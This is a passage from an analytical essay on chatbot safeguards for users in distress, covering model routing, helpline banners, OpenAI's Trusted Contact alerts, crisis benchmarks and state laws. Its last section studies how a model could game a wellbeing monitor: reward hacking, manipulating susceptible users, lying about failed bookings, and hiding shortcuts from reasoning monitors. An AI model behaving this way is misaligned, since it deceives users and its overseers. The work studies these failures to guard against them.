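Routing message by message can make this worse. If a router flagged a random quarter of the messages in a 40-message conversation, the voice would change about 15 times. The true number would be lower because real flags cluster around difficult subjects. But in the CV case, the remark about not seeing much point in things could still go to one model and the message about the phone bill to another. A router could avoid this with hysteresis, staying with the second model until several messages in a row score low. Developers can also train their models to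 sound alike. OpenAI does not want a move to higher reasoning in GPT-5.6 to feel like "switching to a different model with its own tone or style".

Because crises are rare, most switches will probably be false alarms. That would be acceptable if the second model's replies were just as good for people who aren't in crisis. A company that believes switching is nearly harmless will set a low threshold, which may be why ChatGPT switched models in response to affection as well as despair. The complaints suggest that switching did more than minimal harm, which would justify a higher threshold.

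People can also learn from false alarms what not to write. Anyone who read Lex's comparison could conclude that leaving out the compliment and the name would keep them on the model they chose. Nobody appears to have measured how many people changed their wording. If someone stops mentioning dark thoughts for the same reason, the router and every other safeguard that relies on the user's words lose that evidence. A router that reads the whole conversation would be less sensitive to single words, but it would also miss anything the user left out.

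Some users also lose a model they deliberately chose. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who felt bereft when GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, disappeared in August 2025, and says the lack of warning made it worse. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, its safety router began switching individual messages to another model. A company could reasonably argue that strong attachment to one model is itself a reason for caution, especially if that model handles crises badly, but this is a better reason for retiring the model openly, as OpenAI eventually did, than for replacing it mid-conversation.

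### Switching silently or openly

One argument for not telling the user about the switch is that the notice is itself an intervention. A user who is told that her conversation has moved to a safety model learns that software has judged her to be at risk. She may be insulted if the judgment is wrong, or feel exposed and stop talking if it is right. The notice also interrupts her and shows her which words to avoid if she doesn't want to be switched again. Chatbots also change models for other reasons, such as usage limits, and few people would want an explanation each time.

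The case for disclosing the routing is partly that it respects users' autonomy and partly that they find out anyway. In September 2025, users learned about the router from technical data and social media, and many felt deceived. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring false alarms. Lex could study the router only because the data showed the name of the active model.

OpenAI's compromise was for ChatGPT to name the active model when asked, but this helps only people who already suspect a switch. It also requires the product's own records to be right, since a wrong label is arguably worse than none. In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that ChatGPT labeled replies as coming from GPT-5.6 Sol when the technical data listed a smaller model. These reports concerned an apparent fault rather than safety switching.

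Anthropic is more open about switching models for a different reason. When a safeguard against cyberattacks or biological weapons blocks a request to one of its Fable models, the conversation may move to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains why this happens and how users can manage it. A safety router for distress could not give users all of that control, because some of the people it is meant to protect would most want to turn it off.

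A provider could show the name of the model beside every reply, in the same small type whether the reason for a switch was a hard question, a usage limit or a sign of distress. Users would then know which model had replied without having to ask, and without reading a judgment about their mental health. A public help page could explain the possible reasons for a switch, including distress, and roughly what triggers one. This would not satisfy people who want to keep their chosen model at all times, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce users' anger about being switched, but it would let researchers count the switches.

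## Handing the user over to a human

A handoff involves a human, who can stay on the phone with the user, visit her or take her to a hospital, whereas a router only switches her to another model. A handoff can also take more decisions away from her than any other control mechanism. She still makes every decision herself if the reply only gives her a helpline number, but a call to the police may leave her with no say in what happens.

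### Six forms of handoff

The table starts with the form that leaves the user most control. The last column covers the chatbots of large AI companies.

| Form | What the user still decides | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply names a helpline | Everything | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| A banner links to a helpline | Whether to use it or ignore it | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| The system transfers her to a counselor | Whether to accept, and what to say | None known in February 2026 |
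| Company staff review the conversation | Little, once software has flagged it | OpenAI |
| The company alerts someone she knows | Who that is, if she is an adult who enrolled | OpenAI |
| The company contacts emergency services | Nothing | None known for self-harm in February 2026 |

The order is not strict, because a mild form of handover can lead to a drastic one. For example, some helplines call the police if they think a caller is in imminent danger, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026).

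A model can refer a user to human help by including helplines in its reply, which requires nothing outside the model. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) said the company trains ChatGPT to encourage people at risk to contact someone they trust or a professional, and to give them local crisis resources. Anthropic trains Claude to do much the same.

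On Claude.ai, a separate detection system triggers a banner with helpline links, so the banner can appear even if Claude mentions no helpline in its reply. The links depend on the user's location and come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the system also responds when someone asks how to help another person in distress. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says users can also make a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the planning tool, which takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account.

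Users can dismiss the banner, and once it has appeared, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. This prevents nagging, but if the user in the CV case dismissed it at midnight and wrote something much darker at 12:30, she would see a helpline only if Claude mentioned one in its reply. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is reasonable given how easy the banner is to dismiss.

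ChatGPT has a similar message, which also uses ThroughLine's directory. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says the message can appear in response to pages a user visits in its Atlas browser, as well as to what she types. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) describes a more persistent card in Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a helpline, or visit its website. Once someone has used the card, it stays on screen for the rest of the conversation.

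**Live transfer.** In health care, a warm handoff means that one provider connects the patient directly to the next instead of giving her a phone number. A chatbot could do this by asking for permission, opening a chat with a counselor and passing on a summary. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no large AI company that connected users directly to human support this way. Claude's banner can lead to a chat with a trained person, but the user has to start it and explain everything again, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares conversations with helplines. This protects her privacy, but repeating herself may be hard at such a time. A company could make this easier by having the chatbot draft a short summary for her to edit and send, or to read aloud.

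OpenAI's reviewers check some conversations before the company alerts a parent or chosen contact. Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user or third party reports a concern, but its protocol doesn't mention alerting relatives. Mind Companion, which is designed for clinics, locks the user out until a clinician has reviewed the case.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but was not reporting cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz had found no company that reported self-harm cases to the police.

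### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI had offered alerts to parents before it extended the idea to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on May 7, and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe four steps:

1. **Enrollment.** The user chooses one adult in her settings and enters that person's email address. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If they don't, the feature stays off.
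2. **Warning.** If the monitor detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact. It encourages her to get in touch first and suggests how to start the conversation.
3. **Human review.** A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.
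4. **Alert.** If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. It says that the user discussed suicide in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

The warning gives the user a chance to act before anyone else does. But a user determined to hide her plans could then remove the contact, which users can do at any time. OpenAI does not say whether removing the contact would stop an alert already under review.

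Human review makes alerts more accurate. Suppose 11% of the monitor's flags are right, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 0.1%. If reviewers discard nine in ten false alarms and keep every real case, 55% of the alerts will be right. That is above the example threshold for alerting a relative, even the higher one of 40%, which accounts for harm to the user's autonomy. Enrollment reduces that harm because the user agreed to the alerts and chose who would receive them.

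Handing the user over to a human means that a stranger may read some of the most private things the user has ever written. OpenAI promises that, for this feature, no human will review a conversation unless ChatGPT has warned the user. The promise doesn't cover review for other reasons, such as threats to other people. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots in general lack the protections that US health privacy law gives to medical records, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps such disclosures or what it does with them.

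Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but makes the alert harder to act on. The contact can't tell whether the user made a vague remark or described a plan, so they don't know whether to message her in the morning or drive over at once. The alert also reveals the most sensitive fact, that she discussed suicide, without the context that might help the contact spot a mistake. The sample alert does warn that the system may have misinterpreted the conversation. OpenAI could let users choose in advance how much an alert reveals.

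### Whether the reviewers can keep up

OpenAI has not published how many people review these conversations, how many they handle or how often they meet the one-hour target. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. As a rough illustration, if 1% of them had enrolled a contact, each had one conversation flagged per week and each review took ten minutes, reviewers would need more than 1,600 hours a week.

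This would produce 10,000 reviews a week, or about 60 an hour, enough to keep ten reviewers busy day and night. Since a week has 168 hours, filling each position around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so the company would need more than 40 people, or more than 400 if 10% had enrolled.

OpenAI probably doesn't flag every mention of suicide, which would reduce these numbers, but false alarms would raise them. Flags are also unlikely to arrive evenly. If most came late at night, a team large enough for the average hour would fall behind when it was needed most. The company could then hire more reviewers, accept longer waits or raise the threshold for flagging, but users would not be able to tell if it had raised the threshold.

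The hour is only part of the delay, because an alert sent at 2 a.m. may go unread until the contact wakes up. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and tells users not to rely on it alone.

### A feature that few people may know about

Trusted Contact does nothing for someone who hasn't enrolled. In September 2026, NPR found that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague then created a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention the feature during setup. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

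The feature did not work in voice mode at the time, which may partly explain the wrong answer. NPR also checked only a handful of people. An OpenAI spokesperson said adoption was good but gave no numbers. She also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing and appears suicidal. But that is a bad time to choose a contact, send an invitation and wait for the contact to accept.

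Low enrollment can cancel out the benefit of a good monitor. Suppose 5% of people in danger have enrolled, the monitor catches 60% of them, reviewers confirm 90% of those cases, and half the contacts see the alert in time. In this invented example, the system would reach 1.4% of people in danger. A perfect monitor would raise this to 2.3%, while enrolling 25% of people would raise it to 6.8%.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organization runs peer support groups, said that group members who had experienced suicidal thoughts had asked for a contact they could set up while thinking clearly.

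Others may never enroll, however easy it is, because naming a contact requires believing that somebody would want the call. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others.

Parental alerts depend less on the teenager's willingness to ask for help, but they can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report describing such failures. A missed alert may be worse than having no alerts if parents take the silence to mean their child is fine.

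### Why detecting a crisis is not enough

Even the mildest handoff requires the model to act after it recognizes the danger. *DistressBench* measured how often models did so in 718 conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, meeting 88.4% of a checklist by weight; the median was 71.4%. Reference replies revised by the clinicians met 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could consult the checklist.

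Rein and colleagues found that a model fully recognized the crisis in 36,337 conversations, about 68% of those where they could measure both recognition and resources. In 12,824 of these 36,337 conversations (35.3%), the model left out at least one resource item, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a model could miss one item and still offer help. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 incomplete cases to see what the models had offered.

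| What the model offered | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A named crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route that was adequate for the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If 5.5% of the incomplete cases offered no route to human help, that is about 2% of all fully recognized crises, so the usual problem was incomplete or generic advice. For someone who has said she is afraid to phone strangers, "please reach out to a crisis line" is incomplete even though it mentions human help. A better reply would offer a text service or ask which friend she could message now.

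Some of the omissions may be deliberate. In 21% of the incomplete cases with several turns, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply, and only the final reply counted. A person might also avoid repeating a phone number. When the researchers prompted models to compare their own replies with ones that included the missing resources, the models explicitly justified the omission in 39.4% of their explanations.

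The models also did only slightly better when the danger was closer. They averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it, although the two groups had different checklists.

A safeguard can also stop the reply altogether when it detects something. A filter caused one model to return no text in 7.5% of conversations. It blocked 34.2% of conversations that followed a pattern of escalating distress but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted only harmful replies would treat each blocked reply as a success, even though an agitated user would receive nothing, not even a phone number.

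The product around the model can fill some of these gaps. A banner appears regardless of what the model writes. In the Ash audit, the chatbot itself gave resources in nearly all the cases that the separate classifier had missed. *DistressBench* tested models without banners or alerts, so users of the finished products may see more ways to get help than its results suggest. But only the model or a human can respond to someone who explains why she won't use a banner.

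### When handing off feels like being turned away

A referral can do harm if it seems to end the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* measured one sign of this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. In July of that year, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, including a past attempt, a stressful event such as losing a job, and hopelessness, one per message in random order. The participants put each message into their own words and recorded what the model's reply contained, producing 829 rated replies.

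The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but only 41% of its replies named a specific resource. Just 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and these invitations became rarer as the client revealed more. A seventh message mentioning past self-injury had an estimated 0.8% chance of receiving one, about a sixth of the chance for the same disclosure in a first message.

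As the conversation continued and a client revealed more, the model became more likely to acknowledge that her situation was serious and less likely to tell her she could keep talking about it. She might conclude that she had said too much. The paper warns that this could feel like abandonment, especially to someone who chose a chatbot because she expected it not to judge her. It also cites clinical research suggesting that asking people about suicide doesn't give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce such thoughts.

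The study can't show how real users would feel, because therapists wrote the messages and rated the replies. Users can also keep typing even if the reply doesn't explicitly invite them to. The result comes from a single model, less capable than today's best, and the clients followed a script whatever the model said. Still, the study identifies a feature that developers can easily measure, which is whether a reply explicitly invites the user to keep talking. A chatbot that gave a helpline while politely encouraging the user to leave would get full marks on a test that checks only for the helpline.

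Saltz and Leibowicz similarly argue that a product that immediately ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may not be giving adequate support by clinical standards. As of February 2026, they listed Gemini as redirecting people to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when it flagged a high probability of self-harm. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should remain supportive while encouraging contact with humans.

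But a chatbot that always invites more conversation could replace the person it recommends. A good handoff could keep the conversation open for a limited purpose. In the CV case, if the user said she was thinking of suicide, the chatbot could offer to help her write a text to her sister, then ask whether she had sent it. This would keep her company while moving her toward someone who can be with her in person. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with an ordinary referral.

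### What happens after the referral

No AI company appears to have published how many users contact a helpline after seeing its number, or how they fare afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that studies show crisis counseling reduces distress. Any such benefit depends on getting through to a counselor, and the companies' help pages also explain what to do if the line is busy. Bell and Richardson (2026) announced in *An update on our mental health work* that Google would give $30 million to crisis helplines. Tolomia reports that the money is meant to expand the helplines' capacity over three years. If chatbots refer many more people to helplines, the number of counselors may matter as much as the accuracy of the monitor.

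Evidence from ordinary health care suggests many people will not follow a referral. Saltz and Leibowicz cite estimates that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They describe a model in which a person in distress must pass several filters to reach care: someone must recognize the problem, she must disclose it, someone must refer her, and she must be able to get an appointment. A chatbot can help with the early filters, but it can't remove the cost of treatment or shorten a waiting list.

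The form of the referral also matters. Among adolescents with depression or anxiety, warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals, according to research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite. That research involved human providers, so we can only infer that transferring a chatbot user to a counselor would work as well. But it suggests that companies should test warm handoffs, which none of them was known to offer.

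There is even less evidence on unwanted contact. In their consultations, Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency intervention can be especially dangerous for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. These accounts show that some people are harmed, but not how common the harm is. No published study appears to have measured what happens when a chatbot company alerts the police or a relative.

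Unwanted contact can also make people disclose less. Suppose that offering a helpline would prevent 20 suicide attempts among 1,000 people who reveal suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, while calling the police would prevent 30. If news of the police calls led half of those people to hide their thoughts, the calls would prevent only 15. The company would also record fewer crises, because fewer people would disclose them.

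Accurate detection does not solve this problem, because suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. Robert Litman, who helped found the first suicide prevention center and is quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A reviewer can therefore be right that a user is suicidal and still have little idea whether the user will act tonight. This is a strong reason to reserve emergency services for signs of immediate danger, such as an attempt already under way, and to use gentler forms of handoff for everyone else.

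Contacting the family can also harm the user. A parent may be the cause of a teenager's distress, or may learn something from the alert that the teenager had good reason to hide. Adults who use Trusted Contact avoid much of this danger because they choose the person themselves. Teenagers with parental alerts have less choice, so it is more important to review each alert carefully and limit what it reveals.

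### What California and New York require

The California State Legislature's *CA SB243*, a bill on companion chatbots, became law in October 2025. Under the law, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include giving users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

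A summary from the California State Legislature (2025) adds that people injured because an operator broke the law can sue. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the reports will include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users.

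New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

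Both laws require only handoffs that leave the user in control. A company can comply by showing a notice that names a helpline, without employing reviewers, alerting relatives or offering a live transfer. This is a sensible minimum, because more drastic handoffs could do harm if every small developer had to build them. But a notice can satisfy the law even if the chatbot's reply is cold or the user never calls. California's reports will count the referrals companies make, so a company whose monitor raised many false alarms could report more referrals than a company that helped more people.

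## Whether the model could learn to game the monitor

A chatbot could improve the wellbeing signal by getting users to stop expressing distress instead of relieving it. Some users may already hide distress by avoiding words that trigger a router, but in this case the change would come from the model's replies. The argument that a model could learn to do this has four premises:

1. The signal influences something the model is optimized for.
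2. The model can change the signal without changing the user's state.
3. Doing so is easier than helping.
4. Optimization finds the easier way.

The argument needs all four, so a developer can block it by making any one of them false.

### A toy case

Suppose a chatbot is answering a distressed user. It can ask what is wrong and work through it with her (reply A), or change the subject to something pleasant (reply B). The monitor checks only whether her next message expresses distress.

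| Reply | Users who feel better | Users who stop voicing distress |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 0% | 70% |

The monitor prefers B, although it classifies every message correctly. The mistake is to treat silence as recovery.

A more detailed score might not fix this. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores a simulated user's next message as +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. Suppose that users who feel better write a positive message, those who only drop the subject write a neutral one, and the rest write a negative one. Reply A then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and reply B averages −0.3, so B still scores slightly higher.

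Now suppose the chatbot starts by giving reply A 90% of the time. The developer keeps the conversations in which the user stopped voicing distress, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. Conversations with reply B pass this filter 7/3 times as often as those with reply A, so each round multiplies the odds of reply B by 7/3.

| Rounds of training | Share of replies that are B | Users who stop voicing distress | Users who feel better |
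|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% | 24% |
| 3 | 59% | 53% | 12% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% | 3% |

The developer would see the success rate nearly double while the share of users who felt better fell from 27% to 3%.

Reply B becomes more common because the filter keeps it more often, so the model doesn't need to intend any of this or even represent the monitor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could ask which pressures make the model change the subject more often, without settling whether it is trying to deceive anyone.

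### How the signal can get back to the model

The argument's first premise is false if the model's weights are fixed and nobody feeds the signal back to it. Suppose a classifier triggers a helpline banner and the company never uses its flags for anything else. If a reply happens to silence a user, the model does not become more likely to write such replies in future. It may still change the subject because of its earlier training, but it has not been rewarded for this through the monitor's signal.

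The best objection to the whole argument is that a model can't learn to game a monitor if it is never trained on the monitor's signal. A developer can choose to keep the signal out of training, but even with fixed weights, a scorer that picks among candidate replies can favor the ones it wrongly rates highly. The signal can also feed back into the model's behavior in four other ways.

When the monitor's score is used as a training reward, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. *RLVER* (2025) does this with simulated users. Each has a personality, a background, a goal, a hidden intention, and an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after each reply. The final score becomes the model's reward. The paper presents this as protection against reward hacking, because the score comes from the simulation instead of an opaque reward model. But the score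 doesn't measure a real person's emotions, so a model could learn replies that please the simulated user and leave real users no better off.

A model could learn to game the monitor through the choice of its training data. A company that trained only on conversations that "ended well" according to the monitor would be running the process in the toy case, even if nobody called the signal a reward. In a related theoretical analysis of agents that are copied according to their behavior, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that the ways of handling conflicting goals that persist depend on what the selection process rewards.

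Product tests can create pressure to game the monitor. A company might give two versions of a chatbot to different users and keep the version with fewer distress flags. It might compare two system prompts or two thresholds the same way, without retraining anything. One comparison exerts little pressure, but a company that runs hundreds a year is selecting for whatever lowers the number of flags.

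A model with fixed weights could game the monitor if its prompt includes the monitor's scores and an instruction to change them. Mind Companion, the therapy chatbot, already puts its emotion scores into the prompt for the next reply. A score alone gives the model no reason to lower it, but if the prompt also said "bring the sadness score below 0.3", the model could do so by changing the subject. No published experiment appears to have tested this. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the model the user's own words and a task, without the score.

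No company appears to have announced that it trains a chatbot on a distress monitor's scores for real users. But an accident at OpenAI involved three of these routes, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the signal. An update released on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on those ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

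In product tests, the small group of users who then tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

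### Whether quieting the user is possible, and easier than helping

A monitor that checks only the latest message easily satisfies the second premise. The best objection is that a developer can build a monitor whose risk score stays high after a statement of suicidal intent until something in the conversation resolves it. Changing the subject would then not lower the score. Mind Companion's lock is an extreme version of this, since only a clinician can remove it.

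This prevents one way of gaming the monitor, but the model can still keep the score low by never giving the user an occasion to disclose anything. If it finishes the CV without asking about the sleepless week, the user may never mention that she has thought of suicide, and even a monitor that retains the whole conversation will have no disclosure to score. A developer would have to check how often the chatbot asks such questions as well as how users answer them.

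Whether quieting the user is easier than helping depends on the user's problem. In the toy case, reply A would score higher on the monitor if it ended distress in more than 70% of users. Help can do that for some problems. For example, someone who is panicking because she can't find a form will calm down when the chatbot finds it, and no distraction would work as well. For such problems, rewarding the model when the monitor detects less distress would reward it for helping.

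A chatbot can change what someone writes in one message, but it can rarely end a slow-changing state such as loneliness or dependence that quickly. In the four-week steering trial, warmer settings lifted people's mood right after a conversation but did not improve their emotional health. A model trained on the user's next message would have learned from the lift in mood but not from the lack of improvement in emotional health. Growing dependence is also particularly easy to hide, because the model can remove signs of attachment from the transcript by discouraging the user from expressing affection.

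### Models trained on users' approval

The fourth premise, that optimization will find a shortcut if one exists, has the most experimental evidence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

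The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky behavior and political questions. In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use, and approved of replies that encouraged it. The model rarely encouraged such temptations before training, but it learned to within a few rounds.

Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers then made only some users susceptible, with backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others made their own decisions and rated appropriate advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the rest properly. It did so even without being told that those users were gullible.

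A wellbeing monitor is supposed to detect overdependence, among other states. If a system put a label such as "dependent on the chatbot" into the context and also trained the model on users' reactions, the label could help the model single out the people the monitor was meant to protect. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but their model needed only a cue that distinguished the two groups.

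Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such behavior. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Manual checks can miss it too. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the affected users were that rare, a random sample of 100 users would include none of them 86% of the time.

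The obvious fixes were unreliable. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, and training with the filter taught it to talk users out of booking instead. When asked to reason before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that accepted this reasoning as true would have classified the advice as harmless.

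These results apply only partly to wellbeing signals. They show that a model can learn through training to find and target a weakness in feedback, even a rare one. But the researchers designed the simulated users to have that weakness, so the results don't show how common it is. The reward was a rating rather than an estimate of the user's state, and a wellbeing monitor might well flag a user who said he was going back to drugs, however pleased he sounded. The models are also old and small by current standards, although similar effects appeared in the larger Gemma 2 27B.

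*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. A team at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when users would add a "Love" reaction, a heart, to a chatbot's reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team then used this reward model together with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a Llama 3 70B chatbot. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

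| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model therefore learned to end conversations. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts were also about half as likely to end a reply with a follow-up question.

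This is close to reply B. In one example, a user tells the chatbot that the day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply the reward model scored higher leaves out that question, adds that tough times are temporary and then lists resources. A distress monitor might favor it too, because a user who isn't asked may say less about how bad things are. The hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which are also the conversations where a wellbeing monitor would be most useful.

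Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. This accuracy did not prevent the goodbyes, because getting hearts is not the same as giving good help. A developer who validated a distress monitor on existing conversations could make the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect because users choose to give hearts, whereas a distress score is inferred from everything a user writes. The study also did not measure whether anyone felt better or worse.

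Training doesn't always teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes many attempts to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. This is the best objection to the fourth premise, because a model can't be rewarded for something it never tries. But a chatbot changes the subject, reassures people and says goodbye all the time, so the monitor could start rewarding these habits immediately.

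*Echo-N1* (2025) compared ways to reward a chatbot during training for empathetic conversation. A reward model that gave each reply a single number led to severe reward hacking, while a generative model as the judge kept training stable. Comparing replies with a reference answer and giving only yes-or-no rewards also made hacking less likely.

Newer models may also be less inclined to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But changing the subject does not look like cheating, so a model that avoids every recognizable form of cheating could still learn that distressed users respond well to a cheerful digression.

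### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

The experiments above rewarded models for a good signal, but a developer might instead penalize a bad one. A training run at Google shows a related risk. Developers monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. If training also acts on that reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

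Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect using an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

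Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

Google's model wrote the text that the training acted on, so it could change that text directly. A distress monitor reads the user's messages, which a chatbot can change only by influencing the user, and that is harder and less predictable. The run is therefore weak evidence that a model would learn to silence users.

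That evidence applies much better to monitors of the chatbot's own behavior, such as the detectors Microsoft's researchers built for claims of emotion or encouragement of attachment. If a developer penalized every flagged reply, the model might stop claiming to love the user and start mentioning how quiet the afternoon had been without her. There would be fewer flags, but the user might remain just as attached. Monitors that read activations aren't automatically safe either. Work listed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that training against a detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector.

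### What a developer can do, and what it costs

**Keeping the signal out of training** makes the first premise false. It takes the least computing power of the remedies, but the company has to be disciplined about keeping flags out of the data it selects for training and out of the figures it uses to choose between versions, prompts and thresholds. The company also loses useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a burst of distress after a particular kind of reply probably does too.

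A developer can recover some of that information by having clinicians judge the replies in flagged conversations and training the model on those judgments. This rewards the model for what it wrote rather than for how the user reacted. But clinicians' time is expensive, and a model can learn to satisfy a checklist without helping the user. A cheaper compromise is to give the signal a small weight, as Meta did in its milder version. That version did not repeat its goodbyes, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the version with no weight on hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness, but did not test this.

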